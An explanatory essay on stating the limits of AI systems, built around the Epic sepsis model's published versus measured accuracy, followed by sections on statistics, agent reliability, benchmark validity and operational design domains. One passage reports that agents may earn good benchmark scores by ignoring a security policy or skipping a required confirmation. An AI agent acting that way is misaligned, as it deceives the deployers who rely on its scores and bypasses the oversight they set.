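Epic's documentation for the first version of its sepsis model gave a precise-looking range of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's "area under the curve", or AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital reported an AUC of only 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

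The hospital treated a score of 6 or more as an alarm, a threshold within the range Epic recommended. The table shows the results for 38,455 hospital stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model identified 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and its specificity was 83%. 12% of its alarms were correct (its positive predictive value), so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

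The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between the two AUCs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which doctors and hospitals use inconsistently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and left out scores from after that point. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, criticized Epic for using a definition that matters little to hospitals and patients, but didn't call its analysis wrong.

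Epic replied that the hospital had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Doctors and nurses on a ward would want a higher one, with fewer false alarms. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's view that each health system must set thresholds for each type of user. That advice is sound, but it doesn't answer the criticism. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases even at the low threshold and would have missed more at a higher one, and AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

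The company also pointed to 183 patients whom the model might have helped, because it flagged them and they had not received antibiotics in time. That is a real benefit, but the model raised about 38 alarms for each such patient.

### Why one accuracy figure cannot serve two hospitals

Positive predictive value depends on how common sepsis is. In a group of patients, the true alarms are the patients with sepsis multiplied by the sensitivity. The false alarms are the patients without sepsis multiplied by the share of them that set off the alarm, which is 1 − specificity. So

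positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

At Michigan the prevalence was 6.6%:

(0.066 × 0.33) / (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.17) ≈ 0.12

Suppose the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when it is used in a hospital where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, or in a unit where 15% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | 2% have sepsis | 6.6% (Michigan) | 15% |
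|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 7 | 22 | 50 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 13 | 44 | 100 |
| False alarms | 167 | 159 | 145 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 82% | 80% | 76% |

The last row shows what most people would understand by "accuracy". It is highest where the model's alarms are least often right, because most patients there are healthy and easy to classify. A program that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate in the first hospital.

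If a developer publishes sensitivity and specificity, a hospital can at least combine them with its own sepsis rate to estimate what share of alarms will be correct. This is only a first estimate, since sensitivity and specificity also vary between groups of patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). The younger group's sensitivity and specificity, combined with the older group's sepsis rate, imply that about 77% of alarms for the older group would be correct, but only 14% were. The alarm went off for fewer than 1% of younger patients without sepsis, compared with 32% of older patients without sepsis.

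### What later evaluations found

Some later results for the first version were even worse than Michigan's, and others were much better. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) covers a hospital where 10.2% of patients had sepsis according to their diagnosis codes. The model identified 86% of these patients, and 34% of its alarms were correct. After the hospital switched the alerts on, the death rate among high-scoring patients who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of the fall.

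The figures also depend heavily on which scores the researchers count. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) analysed 77,582 hospital stays, again at Michigan, in three ways with the same threshold. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also left out scores from after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, suspects that the model's scores partly reflected signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

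Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a similar problem in two emergency departments in Houston. Half the alarms for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. The table shows how much the share of correct alarms varies with the counting method.

| Study | Method of counting | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues, version 1 | All scores up to discharge | 16% |
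| | Only scores before sepsis | 8% |
| | Only scores before sepsis and before any sign of treatment | 5% |
| Ostermayer and colleagues, version 1 | Sepsis at any time during the stay | 31% |
| | Sepsis within six hours of the alarm | 8% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, version 2 | One result per hospital stay | 14.5% |
| | Hourly checks, each looking eight hours ahead | 4% |

A manager planning how many patients staff will have to see needs the per-patient figure from Tuttle and colleagues. A nurse who gets repeated alerts about the same patient will experience something closer to the per-alert figure, which means 24 false alerts for every true one.

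The second version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the first at every site and every threshold when Wong and colleagues compared them on 227,091 patient visits. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured itself. Yet the four health systems still couldn't all use the same instructions. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

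| Health system | Score needed | Sepsis rate | Specificity | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many more patients than Emory does. MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's sepsis rate but a higher share of correct alarms, because the model's specificity was much higher there. The thresholds differed this much even though all four sites had adjusted the model to their own past patients before using it.

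Even the definition of sepsis changes measured performance. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 patient visits and the same scores, and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The sepsis rate ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, depending on the definition.

A usable entry therefore has to state the threshold, the patients, the definition of sepsis and the scores counted. With the results of Tuttle and colleagues, it could be quite short:

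> We tested the standard version at three hospitals near Boston in 2024, with the alarm threshold set at a score of 25. It caught 62% of patients who developed sepsis (Sepsis-3 definition), based on scores from the eight hours before onset. One in seven patients who triggered an alarm had sepsis. Among patients over 69 who did not develop sepsis, one in three triggered an alarm. Each hospital should find its own threshold before switching the alarms on.

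### How much a test can prove

The number of cases tested limits how precise a figure can honestly be. If a tool gets 40 of 50 cases right in some group of patients or applicants, its true rate there may not be 80%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the range is 67% to 89%. Quadrupling the number of cases to 200, with 160 right, would only halve the width of the range, giving 74% to 85%.

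Many developers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). When a model gets everything right, this interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such intervals on simulated test results. The 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and even less often on smaller tests. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for small tests with yes-or-no outcomes, after trying several methods on synthetic and real data.

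The interval only needs to be narrow enough for the decision at hand. The invented ranking tool gave low marks to 33 of 150 suitable applicants who wrote in a second language (22%, with an interval of 16% to 29%). For the other applicants, the interval is 5% to 9%. A recruiter would read the second-language files first whether the true rate was 16% or 29%, so the developer doesn't need a larger test for that purpose, though it probably would if it had tested only 15 such applicants.

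Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes far more test cases. The rule used for drug trials in which no side effects are observed applies here too. If an AI agent completes 3,000 trials without deleting a file by mistake, its failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. An employer that runs it 20,000 times a year should be prepared for up to 20 mistaken deletions a year.

Even that assumes 3,000 independent trials. Developers often run a few prompts many times, and runs of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tested language models on strategic games, found that intervals allowing for this were typically about four times as wide. An interval narrows with the square root of the number of trials, so one four times as wide reflects a sixteenth as many independent trials. If the same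 held for the file-deleting agent, its 3,000 trials would be equivalent to fewer than 200 independent ones, and a failure rate of 1 in 65 would still be possible. A statement of test results should therefore give the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs.

### Why language models and agents are harder

Unlike a sepsis model, which receives the same kinds of data about every patient, a language model accepts anything a user can type. Its developer therefore can't list the conditions under which it fails, and a user often can't tell whether a request resembles the ones the developer tested.

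Small changes in the wording of an instruction can affect whether an AI agent carries it out. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent which handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" is not fit for real customers. They propose measuring robustness to rewording by dividing an agent's success rate on reworded instructions by its rate on the originals. This is one of their twelve measures, which cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Across 15 models and two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), they found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

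A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. One measure of consistency takes the share p of repeated runs that succeed on each task, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36, although both are "80% accurate". The developer of the first agent can tell a deployer which tasks to keep away from it, but a deployer of the second has to check everything it does.

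The same model can also behave differently in different products. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) tested models on one scenario, 30 times under each set of conditions. The 95% interval for how often Anthropic's Claude showed one behaviour was 70% to 95% through the programming interface and 7% to 34% in the chat app. One scenario can't show how common such gaps are, but a limit that a developer measured through one channel may not hold in another, or after an unannounced update.

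Developers mostly describe what language models can do by citing benchmarks, which are a poor guide to the models' limits. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many reused questions that were readily available. One of the paper's examples is a school mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good result on it doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

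With benchmarks for agents, it can also be hard to tell whether the agent succeeded. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cites a finding that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let a trivial agent pass or gave credit for wrong results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a re-analysis of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, in which an early agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4% after corrections for leaked solutions and weak tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) concludes that a score of 82% on such a benchmark doesn't show that the agent has 82% of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

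*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* finds that rankings are more dependable than scores. An employer can therefore use a benchmark to help choose between two agents, but can hardly use it to decide whether the better one is good enough. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that deployers naturally take a good score as a sign that an agent is ready, even though the agent may have earned that score by ignoring a security policy or skipping a required confirmation.

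Developers can still state useful limits if they test narrower tasks. For an agent that arranges job interviews, an invented entry might read:

> We tested 60 scheduling tasks, wording each one five ways and running each wording ten times. The agent completed 48 tasks every time, 9 some of the time and 3 never. All 3 that it never completed involved an applicant in another time zone, so we recommend arranging those interviews yourself. In 4 of the 3,000 runs, the agent emailed the wrong person, so we also recommend keeping the setting that requires your approval before it sends anything.

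A personnel department usually knows whether an applicant lives in another time zone. But it can't know which requests will produce a wrong address, so the instruction for that limit has to apply to every email.

### Operating conditions that someone can check

Makers of automated driving systems also face endless possible situations, so they define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work. These can include environment, geography, time of day, and features of the road and traffic, according to the international standard ISO 34501, quoted in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025). For example, a system might be limited to motorways in daylight without snow. A driver can see whether those conditions are met, and the car can often check them with its sensors and map.

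The developer also uses the domain to decide what to test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that nobody can list every driving situation, but that the test cases must cover all the essential ones within the domain. If the developer has never tested the car in heavy rain, heavy rain shouldn't be in the domain.

A definition also needs a rule for whatever it leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes OpenODD, an industry standard with a restrictive mode that excludes anything the developer doesn't mention and a permissive mode that includes it. Most AI documentation doesn't specify a mode, which is much of the reason lawyers argue over whether a developer who doesn't mention hiring has excluded it.

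*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to AI systems in general. For the ranking tool, a restrictive definition could look like this:

| Condition | Permitted | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the CV | German | The tool, on upload |
| File | PDF or Word, one to four pages, selectable text | The tool, on upload |
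| Job | Junior office jobs in Germany and Austria | The recruiter, when creating the vacancy |
| Purpose | Choosing whom to interview | The employer, through its account settings |
| Anything else | Not permitted | |

A stated limit works well when someone can check whether it applies before using the result. It works less well for a general chatbot, because users can easily tell whether a question is in German but not whether the model will answer it correctly, which matters more. A developer can partly solve this with a confidence score, if tests show that answers marked 90% certain are right about 90% of the time. Otherwise the developer has to limit the tasks or tell users to verify every answer.

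An AI system may also perform badly when every condition is met. A self-driving car may work in rain or at dusk but fail when the two combine. Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, so testing 50 cases of each combination would take 1,600 in total.

### What precision costs, and who should pay

The most obvious drawback of stating limits precisely is length, as crowded drug labels show. Dividing the information into layers helps, provided that each layer contains everything its reader needs for their job. The nurse should see "No reliable score yet: blood count pending" on the screen and never have to open the other layers. The committee that buys the model should get the table of results, and the hospital's statisticians should get the full method.

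Trade secrets are a weaker objection to precise limits than developers suggest, because a limit describes only how a system behaves. Epic said it showed administrators the full formula and put accuracy figures on a website for customers. The Michigan researchers complained that performance documents were confidential and that no independent expert had reviewed them. If only customers can read the results, a hospital can't easily compare two models before it buys one.

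Statisticians worry that a precise figure can create false confidence. A sepsis model's "AUC 0.76 to 0.83" looks carefully measured, and a hospital might reasonably have trusted it more than "performance varies". A confidence interval wouldn't have prevented that misplaced trust, because it accounts only for chance and not for different patients or a different definition of sepsis. Developers should therefore state where, when and how they measured performance beside the figure. If they tested at several sites, the range across sites is more informative than the average.

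Stating some limits could also help people cheat. The ranking tool missed 12 of 200 files in which applicants had hidden text to raise their mark. A recruiter needs to know this miss rate, and that selecting all the text in a file can reveal hidden text. The recruiter doesn't need to know which trick worked, so the developer can keep that private while it fixes the fault. Most limits don't help people cheat. For example, an applicant who learns that the tool misreads scans will send a better file.

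Machine-readable limits would reduce the work for readers. If the developer supplies the operating conditions as a data file, a hospital's record system can hide first-hour scores until the blood count arrives, and a recruitment system can block warehouse vacancies from being sent to the tool. The deployer could also compare the old and new files after an update to see immediately whether a condition had changed. This works only for limits that the developer has stated as checkable conditions, so it also reveals which limits are vague.

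A hospital cannot learn from any of this how well the model works on its own patients. To find out, it can run the model silently, recording scores without showing them to staff, as Tuttle and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues did. But it would need about 92 patients with sepsis to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points either way. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, that requires some 3,100 hospital stays, and narrowing the margin to five points requires about 12,300. A large health system has that many stays within months, but a small rural hospital could need years, by which time Epic may have replaced the model.

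An editorial published with the 2021 study, and quoted by Fierce Healthcare, argued that hospitals should employ people who can do such tests. It also said that more complex models would make local testing harder, and that developers should publish more about performance or provide code and data on request. For small hospitals, the developer is the obvious choice to run these tests. It could pool silent tests from twenty similar hospitals and publish the range of results, which would guide another similar hospital better than its own few cases.

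Employers using language models can start smaller, by rerunning perhaps 50 of their own past cases after each update. A drop from 40 correct answers to 37 could easily be due to chance. But because the cases are the same each time, employers can read the ones whose answers changed, and may notice that all of them were scans.
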